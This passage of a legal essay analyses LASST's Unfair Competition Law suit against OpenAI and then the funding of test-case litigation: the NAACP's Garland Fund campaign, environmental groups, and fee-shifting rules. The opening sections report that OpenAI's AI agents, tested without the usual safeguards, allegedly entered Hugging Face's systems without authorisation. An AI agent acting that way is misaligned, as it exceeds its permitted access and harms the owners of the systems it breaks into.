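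LASST's case starts from the anti-hacking statute, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission, or causing such access. LASST therefore has to show what people at OpenAI knew. It alleges that employees or officers caused the intrusion "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. LASST's best evidence is probably the order of events. According to the complaint, OpenAI ran the tests without its usual safeguards against hacking, took a compromised system offline on July 5, and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents entered Hugging Face on July 10 and 11.

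OpenAI cannot argue in its defence that the agents acted autonomously, because a California law, AB 316, has ruled out that defence since January. But it can argue that nobody at the company knew the agents would attack Hugging Face. If the judge or jury believed that OpenAI had only been careless, LASST could lose its statutory claim, even though Hugging Face might have won a negligence claim.

The anti-hacking statute lets the owner or lessee of the computers or data sue. LASST is neither, so it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff challenge a business practice that breaks some other law, even one the plaintiff could not enforce directly. It also covers practices that are unfair but not otherwise illegal. LASST argues that OpenAI's "insistence on externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" is unfair in this sense, which is close to the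 economic argument for liability.

LASST must also show that it was itself injured. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST claims in its complaint that its staff spent dozens of hours explaining the incident to officials, advocacy groups and the public, time they would otherwise have spent on other projects. They had given three briefings by the time LASST sued.

The suit seeks legal fees and an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. It does not seek damages, because the Unfair Competition Law allows a private plaintiff only an injunction or the return of money or property that the defendant took. The injunction would bar OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents, and from unlawful or unfair business practices. Whitmer told Lotz he hoped the suit would lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop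 models.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri called the intrusion "a serious incident" and said the company had taken action in response. He called the suit "completely without merit" (Sunil, 2026, *OpenAI sued over AI agents' alleged hack of Hugging Face*). The court does not appear to have made any substantive ruling by early December 2026.

An injunction like this would largely repeat what the statute already forbids, though a judge could punish a violation as contempt of court without a new lawsuit. The main part of the order covers only knowing access, so an escape that nobody at OpenAI foresaw might not violate it. The injunction also would not be a binding precedent. If LASST won at trial, OpenAI could accept a narrow injunction and decline to appeal.

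LASST does avoid the risk that a funded plaintiff will settle against her funder's wishes. It wants the precedent, and because it is the client as well as one of the law offices on the case, it can turn down any settlement offer.

### Does staff time count as an injury?

Standing is the requirement that a plaintiff has suffered an injury that the court can remedy. California once let almost anyone sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the general public. Some lawyers used this to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial violations, and in 2004 voters passed Proposition 64 to stop them. A private plaintiff must now have suffered an "injury in fact" and lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

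The leading case on staff time is *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of penalising doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, estimated that its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding, for example by advising doctors and contacting regulators. The California Supreme Court ruled that this could be enough to give the association standing to sue. An organisation has standing if it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens a genuine mission it already had. Resources spent on the lawsuit or on preparing for it don't count.

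LASST's complaint fits this rule fairly well. The dozens of hours it alleges are fewer than 200, but the same court had already held in *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011) that even a trifling loss is enough. At the demurrer stage, the judge must also assume that LASST's account of its hours is true, though LASST would have to prove them later.

OpenAI could reasonably argue that a group that exists to talk to regulators about dangerous technology lost nothing by talking to them about this incident. This argument may fail because the doctors' association was also doing the sort of work it existed to do, but LASST will need to show which projects it put aside. OpenAI could also argue that a briefing on the incident's legal issues, given by lawyers who sued over it within weeks, was preparation for the suit, so timesheets may be important evidence.

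A more ambitious reply would be for OpenAI to ask for *Aetna* to be reconsidered in light of federal law. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion challenged the federal government's looser rules for an abortion drug. The groups argued that they had standing because of what they had spent on research, petitions and public education. The US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" like this. State courts need not follow federal standing rules, but the text of Proposition 64 refers to the standing requirements of the US Constitution, and the *Aetna* court drew on older federal cases that the Supreme Court has since read narrowly.

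A San Francisco trial judge can't do that, because *Aetna* binds every lower court in the state. Under current law, LASST will probably survive the first challenge to its standing. But if OpenAI takes the issue to the California Supreme Court, the parties could spend years arguing over whether LASST may sue, and the resulting precedent would concern advocacy groups rather than AI developers.

LASST's choice of a state court also protects it if OpenAI moves the case to federal court. A federal judge who found that LASST lacked federal standing would have to send the case back to state court rather than dismiss it.

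### Could OpenAI end up paying LASST's lawyers?

In the United States, each side usually pays its own lawyers, win or lose. Section 1021.5 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, often called the private-attorney-general statute, makes an exception for people who enforce the law on the public's behalf. Under this rule, a form of fee-shifting, the losing side pays the winner's lawyers. To qualify, the plaintiff must win, enforce an important right affecting the public interest, and bring a significant benefit to the public or a large group. The cost of the case must also be out of proportion to the plaintiff's own financial stake in it.

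To assess that last condition, California courts multiply the money the plaintiff stood to gain by its estimated chance of winning and compare the result with the legal costs, much as in the test-case example. The woman with a $1 million claim and a 40 percent chance of winning would meet the condition, because she stood to gain $400,000 from a case that cost $4 million. A company with a 60 percent chance of winning $20 million would not, because its expected gain would be $12 million. LASST asks for no money for itself, so it should meet the condition easily. It is harder to predict whether an injunction that restates existing law would count as a significant public benefit.

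The statute's help is limited because only plaintiffs who win can recover their legal fees. Suppose LASST's case also costs $4 million and has a 40 percent chance of success. If LASST recovers the full cost when it wins, the average repayment is $1.6 million, and donors have to cover the other $2.4 million. To break even on average, LASST would need an award of two and a half times the ordinary fee. California judges may increase a fee to reflect the risk of losing, but they don't have to, and an increase of that size would be generous. If LASST loses, it will normally owe OpenAI's court costs, such as filing fees, but not OpenAI's legal fees.

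The statute also does not require a plaintiff to set a precedent to recover fees. In *Graham v. DaimlerChrysler* (2004), the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can recover fees without a judgment if its lawsuit had merit and caused the defendant to change its behaviour, provided the plaintiff tried to settle before suing. OpenAI could tighten its tests, pay LASST's fees and end the case. That would serve the purpose of liability by making people whose computers its agents might otherwise have entered safer, but the next plaintiff would face the same unanswered questions about what a developer must know.

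Public reports also lowered LASST's costs, and later plaintiffs may not have that help. Much of its account of the incident comes from reports that OpenAI and METR published in August, so it could describe what happened inside OpenAI's tests before any discovery. If developers conclude that candid reports lead to lawsuits, they may publish less unless a law requires disclosure.

### The resident who sued too early

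An earlier plaintiff, Hawaii resident and AI safety advocate Tamlyn Hunt, sued OpenAI over the danger of AI without waiting for an incident. He filed the federal suit in 2025, after two years of trying to persuade state legislators to regulate AI. In *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, published in Scientific American, he explained that he wanted the company's products paused in Hawaii until it adopted safety measures it had endorsed, including its old promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research.

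Hunt claimed defective design, failure to warn, negligent design and public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with public rights. He also sued under the public trust doctrine, which obliges a state to protect certain natural resources for its people. He described broad harms. He expected AI to disrupt a substantial share of Hawaii's professional jobs within five to seven years, and feared that it would misuse the islands' language and cultural knowledge.

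The federal court in Hawaii dismissed the case on September 17, 2025, according to midpage's summary, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs a concrete, personal injury that has happened or is about to happen. Hunt argued that his expertise in AI safety gave him a personal stake, but the court disagreed, citing earlier decisions that expertise does not confer standing. It dismissed his public trust claim permanently because that doctrine binds governments, not private companies, and gave him until October 8 to amend his other claims.

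Spending money on precautions would not have helped Hunt much. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), one of the decisions the Hawaii court cited, lawyers and journalists had paid for precautions against government surveillance that they suspected but could not prove. The US Supreme Court held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that is not "certainly impending".

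Unlike Hunt, LASST sued under a state law with a more generous standing rule and over something that had already happened. A minor incident can therefore be enough for a group to seek safer development practices in a California court, while a well-informed prediction of a much larger disaster will usually not give a private citizen standing in federal court. Public officials face fewer of these limits. California's attorney general, for example, can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without showing any injury to the state.

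OpenAI also argued that the regulation of AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president. The Hawaii court did not need to decide that question because it found that Hunt lacked standing, so OpenAI can raise the argument again against a plaintiff who has standing.

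## Who paid for the civil rights test cases?

LASST could sue in its own name, but most groups that want a precedent need an outside plaintiff. For two decades, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) found such plaintiffs for its lawsuits against racial segregation in American education. In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the US Supreme Court finally ruled that states could not segregate public schools by race.

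These cases offered a contingency-fee lawyer almost nothing, because the plaintiffs mostly wanted admission to a school rather than damages. In *Some Legacies of Brown v. Board of Education*, an epilogue to his history of the campaign, Tushnet (2004) writes that the NAACP's members, the plaintiffs and their communities paid for the cases, with foundations contributing a minor share. The most famous contributor, a foundation, paid far less than it had promised.

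### The Garland Fund's $100,000

In 1920 Charles Garland, a 21-year-old Harvard undergraduate who disapproved of private property, refused an inheritance of about $1 million. Roger Baldwin, the founder of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), persuaded him to accept the money and give it away through a new foundation, the American Fund for Public Service, usually called the Garland Fund. The stock market boom of the 1920s nearly doubled the money, according to Witt's *Garland's Million; or, the Tragedy and Triumph of Legal History* (2022). The directors spent most of it on the labour movement, left-wing publishing and workers' education, and by 1929 they thought this spending had achieved little.

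A committee of the Fund then proposed giving the NAACP about $300,000 for lawsuits against racial discrimination. It soon reduced the figure to $100,000, which the board approved in 1930 by six votes to five (Megan Ming Francis, *The Price of Civil Rights*, 2019). When the Depression cut the value of the Fund's investments, the committee reduced its request to $20,000, and the board approved only half of that for the time being. Witt estimates that the NAACP eventually received barely $30,000 in total. Robert Carter, who joined the NAACP's legal staff in 1945 and reviewed Tushnet's history in 1988, put the total at about $20,000. Either figure is roughly half a million dollars in today's money.

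The first payments went to Nathan Margold, a New York lawyer hired for three months to write a plan. Later ones helped pay Charles Hamilton Houston, a former dean of Howard University's law school, who became the NAACP's full-time counsel in 1934. At Howard he had trained Black lawyers to be what he called social engineers (Adams, 2025, *The Radical Fund Behind Brown*). One of them, Thurgood Marshall, succeeded him and founded the NAACP Legal Defense Fund in 1940. The large foundations mostly gave Marshall's organisation no direct support in its early years. Rockefeller Archive Center's *The Supreme Court Ruling* mentions only a few exceptions, including a small Ford Foundation grant for a publication in 1952.

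### Lawyers on a salary

Unlike the law firm in the test-case example, an organisation like the NAACP does not have to earn back what it spends on a case. Its donors want the precedent, so they see its benefit to strangers as a reason to give. Its lawyers earn the same salary whether a case ends in a settlement or a published opinion, so they lose no income if a client refuses to settle.

The free-rider problem moves from the lawsuit to the fundraising. A Black family in Texas would benefit from a ruling whether or not it had ever given the NAACP a dollar. In early 1923 the association thought it needed $25,000 to $50,000 for legal defence. Its legal defence fund grew from $120 that year to $1,068 the next, according to Francis, who found no foundation and no donor of $1,000 or more on its books before the Garland Fund. Members also got a local branch and a cause to share with their neighbours,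 which may be why many paid despite the temptation not to. But income from members builds up slowly. The Garland money was useful mainly because it came early, paying for a plan and a lawyer when the members could not.

### Why Margold wanted one big ruling

In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court allowed states to separate the races as long as the separate facilities were equal. Southern states spent much less on Black schools than on white ones, so the NAACP could have sued for equal spending without asking any court to change the law. Margold advised against this in his 1931 report. Each suit would need an expensive trial about one school district's budget, there were hundreds of districts, and officials who lost could return to unequal spending afterwards. The NAACP would have had thousands of lawsuits at once, and Witt thinks Margold was right about that.

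Margold proposed to attack segregation itself where it came with unequal treatment. If Black and white children attended the same schools, officials would find it harder to fund one group and not the other. He had earlier represented Pueblo tribes in New Mexico and seen officials disregard rights the tribes held on paper. Witt (2025), in *Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part I)*, therefore reads Margold's report as a plan about power over budgets and administration, not about integration for its own sake.

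A judgment about one district's budget mainly helps that district's children, so their parents have some reason to pay for it. But a ruling on segregation helps millions of children whose parents have never heard of the case. Those widespread benefits made Margold's plan a better use of a donor's money, and they are also why no individual plaintiff would have financed it.

### Graduate schools first

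With only $10,000 to spend, Houston dropped a planned campaign against segregated transport and concentrated on education. He kept Margold's goal but started with graduate and professional schools. Most Southern states had no law school for Black students, so a judge could see the inequality without comparing budgets. Building a second law school for a handful of students would also be very expensive, and Carter explains that Houston therefore expected states to open the existing schools instead.

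| Case | What the state had offered | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Pearson v. Murray* (1936) | The chance of a scholarship to study elsewhere | Maryland had to admit Donald Murray to its law school |
| *Missouri ex rel. Gaines v. Canada* (1938) | Tuition fees at a law school in another state | Missouri had to provide a legal education for Lloyd Gaines within its own borders |
| *Sweatt v. Painter* (1950) | A new, separate law school | The new school was not equal, so the University of Texas had to admit Heman Sweatt |
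| *McLaurin v. Oklahoma State Regents* (1950) | Admission, but with a separate desk and separate tables | Oklahoma had to stop separating George McLaurin from other students |
| *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) | Separate public schools | Segregated public schools are unequal even if their buildings and budgets match |

The first four offers would each have given an applicant some sort of education and left segregation in place. Oklahoma's was the most tempting, because McLaurin was already attending the university and could have taken his degree and dropped the case. He continued it, so the Supreme Court had to decide whether a state could separate students inside the same building, and its ruling made separate schools much harder to defend.

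The early cases also show that a win can fail to produce the intended precedent. Maryland lost *Murray* in its own highest court and did not appeal to the US Supreme Court, so the ruling bound nobody outside the state. After *Gaines*, Missouri opened a separate law school for Black students. The NAACP meant to challenge it as inferior, but Gaines disappeared in 1939, and the case ended without a plaintiff.

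By the late 1940s the lawyers were ready to attack segregation directly. They had filed a friend-of-the-court brief in *Westminster School District v. Mendez*, a case about Mexican-American children in California, arguing that segregation was unlawful in itself. Carter recalls that they were then waiting for a trial in which they could present social science evidence of segregation's harm, and *Sweatt* provided one. In 1950 the NAACP moved on to public schools, with suits in Kansas and South Carolina.

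Accounts differ on how far the campaign was planned. Tushnet (1987), in *The NAACP's Legal Strategy against Segregated Education, 1925-1950*, credits its success to the staff's dedication and skill, but thinks they improvised and adapted to the organisation's needs at the time. Carter objected that Margold, Houston and Marshall all had the same final goal. He thought Tushnet had made the campaign look more haphazard than it was by including the lawsuits over Black teachers' pay, which were a separate effort, and by relying on letters when the staff settled most questions in conversation. Carter was involved from 1945, so his account of the later years deserves weight, but he had no first-hand knowledge of the 1930s. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than Carter suggests, because the lawyers had a fixed goal but took whichever cases they could get.

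### What the plaintiffs risked

Ideally, a test-case plaintiff has a story that will move a judge and facts that raise exactly the right legal question. Tushnet found that the NAACP's lawyers could only occasionally choose plaintiffs this way, because few people were willing to sue. Plaintiffs might have to put their plans on hold, and some faced physical harassment. One potential plaintiff struggled to find a job, decided to join the Army and withdrew.

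Donors could pay plaintiffs' legal bills, but the plaintiffs still bore the personal risk, which depended on the kind of case. Carter points out that a teacher who sued for equal pay was suing her own employer, whereas a university applicant might face a mob but did not usually depend on the university for a living. That was another advantage of starting with graduate schools. The public school cases needed parents, who could lose their jobs. Harry Briggs, the first-named plaintiff in the South Carolina case, lost his job at a gas station, and his wife lost hers at a motel.

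Donors also could not turn down a settlement on the plaintiffs' behalf. The lawyers' best protection was to agree on the aim with the plaintiffs before filing. In Prince Edward County, Virginia, the families at first wanted a better high school, even if it remained segregated. They decided to demand desegregation instead, and their suit became one of the cases in *Brown*. The suit continued after the county opened a new high school for Black students in 1953, which might well have satisfied the families' original demand. In some of the early cases over teachers' pay, by contrast, the two sides settled.

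Lawyers outside the NAACP could also bring cases it would not have chosen. In the 1940s the NAACP wanted to challenge racially restrictive covenants, which barred Black people from buying or occupying houses, and it preferred to do so in California, where it thought its chances were best. Other lawyers went ahead with cases in Michigan and Missouri. Marshall needed what Tushnet calls "serious political efforts" to regain control. The Supreme Court then ruled for the Black homeowners in both cases in *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), so the NAACP's judgement about which case to bring could be wrong.

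Tushnet describes a cheaper method that conservative public-interest lawyers used later. They let private clients pay for the early stages of a case, then filed a friend-of-the-court brief or offered to take over once the Supreme Court had agreed to hear it. They did not have to pay for the many cases that settled or went wrong along the way. But this works only if somebody else has both a reason to start the lawsuit and the money to do it, and Black applicants to Southern law schools could seldom have afforded to.

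### Virginia's ban on organised lawsuits

The NAACP's method depended on its freedom to look for plaintiffs and supply them with lawyers. States had long restricted both practices, partly to prevent frivolous lawsuits. In 1956 Virginia tightened its restrictions with five laws. A federal judge, Morris Soper, concluded that the legislature had passed them "for the express purpose of impeding the integration of the races" in the state's schools, according to a history of the case reposted by the legal blogger gwc (2014). One of the laws made it an offence for an organisation to recruit clients for lawsuits in which it had no financial stake.

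The NAACP nearly lost its challenge. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *NAACP v. Button (1963)* recounts that the Supreme Court voted five to four in November 1961 to uphold the law, but two justices in the majority left before the Court announced a decision. One was Felix Frankfurter, who had taught Margold at Harvard and recommended him to the NAACP. The Court heard the case again with two new justices and struck the law down. Justice William Brennan reasoned that the NAACP used lawsuits as a form of political expression rather than to make money, and that the First Amendment protected this use. He said the same protection applied to any group that used lawsuits this way, whatever its views.

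Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. He thought running a lawsuit was professional conduct, which a state could regulate, and he objected to the way the NAACP hired and paid lawyers, recruited litigants and decided in advance what to ask for. His concern for clients was reasonable, since some families might have preferred a better school that was still segregated. But those practices also allow an organisation to produce precedents, so a state that could ban them could stop most test cases.

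Brennan's reasoning protects nonprofit organisations better than it protects lawyers who work for a fee. In 1978 the Court used it to protect an ACLU lawyer who had offered by letter to represent a woman who had been sterilised as a condition of receiving welfare. On the same day, in *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association*, it let Ohio discipline a lawyer who had approached two young car-crash victims in person to sign them up for a contingency fee.

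### Did the funder choose the cause?

Before 1930 the NAACP's main cause was the fight against lynching. Its greatest success in court was *Moore v. Dempsey* (1923), in which the Supreme Court ruled that a trial dominated by a mob is not fair. Francis coded the minutes of the NAACP's board meetings from 1911 to 1940. Racial violence received more attention than labour, voting or education in every year until 1931, and then education rose sharply. She argues that the Garland Fund caused the change, and calls this "movement capture", in which a funder uses its money to redirect an organisation that badly needs it.

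Her best evidence is in the letters. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP in the 1920s, was also the Fund's only Black director. In 1924 he gave the Fund five recommendations, with the campaign against lynching first and school funding last. In 1929 the directors stopped responding to applications and began designing their own projects. Morris Ernst, the Fund's treasurer, pressed Johnson's colleague Walter White to write a proposal the board would accept. Johnson told White that Ernst wanted the "legalistic" plans, "but you ought to make ours". White sent Ernst a draft along the lines Ernst had suggested, adding that he had "no pride of authorship". The plan the board approved covered schools, railway cars, juries and housing, but not lynching.

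Witt thinks the influence ran the other way as well. According to the legal historian Dan Ernst's *Francis and Witt on the NAACP and the Garland Fund* (2020), Witt argued in an exchange with Francis that the NAACP's leaders subtly turned the Fund's money to an agenda they already had. In his account, they persuaded the Fund's board, which preferred strikes, to pay for lawsuits. Most of the directors cared about unions and distrusted courts. W.E.B. Du Bois, the editor of the NAACP's magazine, had asked the Fund in 1924 to pay for a study of school inequality, and Johnson had told Baldwin that better schools would help Black workers join the labour movement.

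The letters Francis cites show that Morris Ernst shaped the proposal and that White resented his influence, but not that the Fund alone chose education. The programme shrank from four subjects to one because the money ran out and Houston thought $10,000 would not cover two. It is also hard to believe that $20,000 or $30,000 kept the NAACP on the same course until 1954, more than a decade after the Fund closed. A weaker version of her argument is more plausible. The Fund was the NAACP's only large donor when it paid for the first plan and the first full-time lawyer, and organisations tend to go on doing what their staff know how to do. Anyone who pays for an organisation's first test cases is likely to have the same kind of influence, whether or not they want it.

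### How much did *Brown* change?

Gerald Rosenberg, a political scientist, argued in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that *Brown* "had virtually no direct effect on ending discrimination". Many school systems in the border states did desegregate. But officials in the deep South resisted for a decade, often by assigning pupils to schools on supposedly neutral grounds that kept the races apart. They gave way only after Congress acted. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let the federal government withhold money from districts that discriminated, and an education act the next year gave those districts substantial funding to lose.

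Rosenberg also doubted that *Brown* had led to those acts indirectly by inspiring the civil rights movement. He found no lasting rise in press coverage of civil rights after the ruling, and few references to *Brown* in congressional debates on civil rights bills or in organisers' explanations of why they were protesting. The Montgomery bus boycott followed the example of boycotts that predated *Brown*. He gave more weight to Black migration to the North, where Black citizens could vote, and to the Cold War, when segregation embarrassed the US government abroad.

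Tushnet agrees that *Brown* did not transform Southern schools, but he thinks Rosenberg's measures are too crude to detect its influence on the civil rights movement. The movement's leaders already knew that segregation was wrong, so they had little reason to cite *Brown* as their motive. But they needed some sign that they could win, and *Brown* was the first such sign from the top of a major national institution. Tushnet also endorses the legal historian Michael Klarman's argument that *Brown* pushed white Southern politicians to defend segregation harder, and that they encouraged or tolerated violence against protesters. In this account, Northern voters saw the violence on television and turned against the South, and Congress responded.

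If Klarman is right, the ruling mattered a great deal, but through a chain of events that nobody at the NAACP had planned and in which some protesters were killed. Desegregation also hurt the campaign's supporters. Witt cites estimates that it displaced nearly 40,000 Black teachers in the 25 years after *Brown*, and Black teachers had been vital members of the NAACP's local branches.

Margold had warned that suits for equal spending would need endless enforcement, one district at a time, and *Brown* turned out to have the same weakness. A school board that ignored the ruling usually risked only a court order to do what the Constitution already required, until Congress threatened its federal funding. Rosenberg's evidence is less discouraging for tort cases, as long as later victims can find lawyers, because a company that ignores a tort precedent risks having to pay damages to each new victim.

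## Who paid for the environmental test cases?

Unlike a student whom a university had rejected because of her race, a group that wanted to save a mountain usually couldn't easily show a court how it had been injured. According to Time (1969), judges had tended to favor people with tangible property at stake. Conservation lawyers therefore had to win the right to sue as well as find the money. In the 1960s and 1970s, foundations paid for many of their cases. From 1970, Congress also passed environmental laws that could make a losing defendant pay the plaintiff's legal costs.

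### Storm King and Mineral King

In 1963 residents and hikers formed the Scenic Hudson Preservation Conference to stop Consolidated Edison, New York's electricity company, from building a power plant at Storm King Mountain on the Hudson River. After the Federal Power Commission licensed the plant, the group, which was funded by private donations, asked a federal appeals court to overturn the licence. In *Scenic Hudson v. Federal Power Commission* (1965) the court ruled that a group with a special interest in an area's beauty and recreation could bring such a challenge, and it ordered the Commission to reconsider. The Commission approved the plant again, and the company didn't abandon it until a 1980 settlement, but other groups could use the 1965 ruling immediately.

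In 1969 the Sierra Club, a large conservation group, sued to stop Disney from building a ski resort at Mineral King, a valley on federal land in California. Its members hiked there, but the club chose not to rely on their use of the valley, because it wanted a broader rule that would let an established conservation group sue for the public. The US Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972). It accepted that damage to scenery or wildlife can be an injury, but required a group to show harm to itself or its members.

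The rule the club got was nearly as useful as the one it wanted, since a large group can usually find a member who uses the land in dispute. The club amended its complaint to say that its members hiked in the valley. The delay also helped. Disney lost interest, and Congress later added the valley to Sequoia National Park.

Plaintiffs must show a real personal connection to the harm. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that a group lacked standing because its members had only visited threatened animals' habitats abroad and hoped to return some day. Tamlyn Hunt's suit against OpenAI failed for a similar reason.

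### The Ford Foundation's grants

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) grew out of a 1966 lawsuit over DDT, an insecticide that harmed birds and fish. Victor Yannacone, a lawyer on Long Island, sued the county's mosquito control commission on behalf of his wife, Carol, and the county stopped spraying. He and several scientists founded EDF the next year. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, the Ford Foundation gave $100,000 to a fund at the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, for more lawsuits against DDT. EDF's cases pushed the federal government to review the insecticide, and in 1972 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned almost all uses. Another Yannacone suit demanded $30 billion in reparations for governments, but the money was never paid.

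Ford then made much larger grants to new environmental law groups. Philanthropy Roundtable gives these totals:

| Group | Ford grants | An early target |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) | $410,000 at its launch in 1970, and $2.6 million in all by 1977 | Army dams |
| Southern California's Center for Law in the Public Interest | $1.6 million | A Los Angeles freeway |
| EDF | $994,000 from 1971 to 1977 | DDT |
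| Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund | $603,000 from 1971 to 1977 | Disney's ski resort |

Together these grants came to about $5.8 million, or very roughly $40 million in today's money. The Garland Fund gave the NAACP about $500,000, also in today's money.

Ford's money nearly didn't arrive, because in 1970 the Internal Revenue Service refused NRDC the tax exemption it needed to receive foundation grants. The agency questioned whether suing over the environment was charitable. *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order* (Sabin, 2015) describes a short, aggressive campaign by NRDC's allies in Congress and the Nixon administration, which persuaded the agency to reverse itself that November. Without the reversal, foundations could hardly have paid for any of these groups.

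Ford also avoided funding the riskiest stage. The Center for Law and Social Policy, a Washington law group, started with grants from smaller foundations. By the spring of 1970 it had won early victories on DDT and the Alaska oil pipeline. Ford made its major grant after these victories, according to *Public interest law* (1976), and Sabin adds that it waited until the centre had added more establishment lawyers to its board. Marian Wright Edelman, who ran another law group, called the little foundations "the most gutsy" and sought many small donors to avoid Ford's conditions.

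Like the Garland Fund, Ford influenced how its money was used. Purdy (2018), in *The Long Environmental Justice Movement*, thinks its choices helped produce an environmental law that neglected the question of who is exposed to pollution. Ford cut back its support for public-interest law firms in 1979, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Environmental Complex*, but by then its grants had given some of them time to find other donors. NRDC was raising $129 million a year by 2014.

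### How a citizen suit works

Purdy notes that Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 with only one vote against it. One section lets "any person" sue a polluter that is breaking an emission limit, or sue the EPA for failing to do something the Act requires, such as issuing a rule by a deadline. These lawsuits are called citizen suits. Congress put similar sections into most of the big environmental laws that followed.

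The plaintiff must first send a notice to the EPA, the state and the polluter, and then usually wait 60 days. During that time, the polluter can comply or the government can sue. If the government sues and pursues its case diligently, the citizen can't start a separate suit over the same violation but can ask to join the government's.

If the citizen suit goes ahead, the court can order the polluter to stop. Since amendments in 1990 it can also impose penalties, now more than $120,000 per violation per day. The money goes to the US Treasury, though the judge may direct up to $100,000 to projects that benefit the public. The plaintiff gets no damages, but the court can order either side to pay for the other's lawyers and expert witnesses when it thinks that appropriate. The Supreme Court has read similar wording elsewhere in the Act to require that the side seeking these fees have at least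 some success.

Environment Texas and the Sierra Club used these rules against ExxonMobil, whose refinery and chemical plants in Baytown, Texas, had repeatedly released more pollution than their permits allowed. The groups relied heavily on reports that Exxon had to file with the state. They sued in 2010, and it took 14 years for an appeals court to uphold a penalty of $14.25 million, even though the case rested on written limits and the defendant's own records.

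"Any person" still needs standing in federal court. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), brought under the similar Clean Water Act, South Carolina residents had stopped swimming and fishing in a river because a company was discharging mercury into it. The Supreme Court held that this was enough for standing, even though the trial judge had found no proof of damage to the river. The Court also held that penalties paid to the Treasury helped these residents by discouraging further pollution.

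Laidlaw had tried to block the suit by asking the state to sue it first. The company's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and Laidlaw and the state settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. The trial judge ruled that this was not diligent prosecution and let the citizens' suit continue.

Citizen suits reduce the free-rider problem because the plaintiff doesn't need a large loss of its own, and the defendant may have to pay for a case that benefits everyone who breathes the air. But these suits mostly enforce limits that Congress or an agency has already set.

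### When the loser pays

Under the American rule, each side pays its own lawyers. In the 1960s and early 1970s, federal judges made an exception much like the one in California's private-attorney-general statute. *The Procedural Attack on Civil Rights* (Albiston and Nielsen, 2007) traces the exception to school desegregation cases, in which judges made stubborn school boards pay the plaintiffs' legal fees.

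In 1973, three environmental groups won a ruling that the Alaska pipeline's route was wider than federal law allowed. Congress then changed the law so that construction could begin. An appeals court ordered Alyeska, the pipeline company, to pay half of the groups' legal fees, but the Supreme Court cancelled the award in *Alyeska Pipeline v. Wilderness Society* (1975). It held that only Congress, not the courts, could make exceptions to the American rule that each side pays its own lawyers. The groups' lawyers had worked more than 4,000 hours, according to Sabin, and nobody paid them for it.

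The Clean Air Act had its own fee clause, so citizen suits under it could continue. Civil rights plaintiffs were worse off because many of the statutes they sued under had no such clause. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Attorney's Fees Awards Act of 1976, which lets a court make the loser pay the "prevailing party" a reasonable attorney's fee. Judges deliberately treat the two sides differently under the Act. A winning plaintiff normally recovers her fees, but a winning defendant recovers fees only if the plaintiff's case was frivolous or groundless.

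Albiston and Nielsen count more than 150 federal policies with some kind of fee-shifting. The government enforces few of them itself. It brought 534 of the 36,096 civil rights suits that began in federal trial courts in 2005, excluding prisoners' cases.

### Conceding before judgment

A fee-shifting law gives the defendant a reason to concede late. Suppose a group has spent $1 million preparing to ask for an injunction and has a 90 percent chance of winning. A trial would cost each side another $200,000. If the defendant goes to trial, it can expect to pay $1.08 million toward the group's lawyers and $200,000 to its own. If it gives the group everything it asked for the day before the trial, the judge dismisses the case as moot because there is nothing left to decide. Whether the defendant still owes the $1 million depends on whether the group counts as the "prevailing" party.

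Nearly every federal appeals court once accepted the "catalyst theory", under which a plaintiff could recover legal fees if her lawsuit had caused the defendant to change its behaviour. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this theory in *Buckhannon Board and Care Home, Inc. v. West Virginia* (2001). West Virginia had ordered a company to close its care homes because some residents could not have escaped a fire unaided. The company sued, the legislature repealed the rule, and the judge dismissed the case. The Supreme Court denied the company its fees, holding that a plaintiff prevails only by winning a judgment or a settlement that a court turns into an order, called a consent decree.

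The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025). Virginia suspended the licences of drivers who had not paid court fines. Some of them won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until trial, after a judge found they would probably win. Virginia then repealed the law before trial. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for seven justices, held that the drivers had not prevailed, because no court had finally decided their claim. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson pointed out in dissent that all 11 appeals courts to consider the question had allowed fees for at least some preliminary injunctions.

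Albiston and Nielsen call the manoeuvre "strategic capitulation", and a group has to allow for it before deciding to sue. In the example, the group's donors would have to cover an average of $120,000 if the case were sure to reach trial, but $560,000 if there were an even chance that the defendant would concede the day before trial.

Both majorities thought this worry speculative. Albiston and Nielsen had surveyed 221 public-interest law groups, and 35 percent said that *Buckhannon* had made their work harder. Groups that brought class actions were more than twice as likely to say so. Roberts answered that a self-reported survey did not change his mind. Self-reporting is a weakness, and the survey also can't count the lawsuits that nobody filed. But the groups most likely to complain were those with the most to lose from a late concession, as one would expect from the arithmetic.

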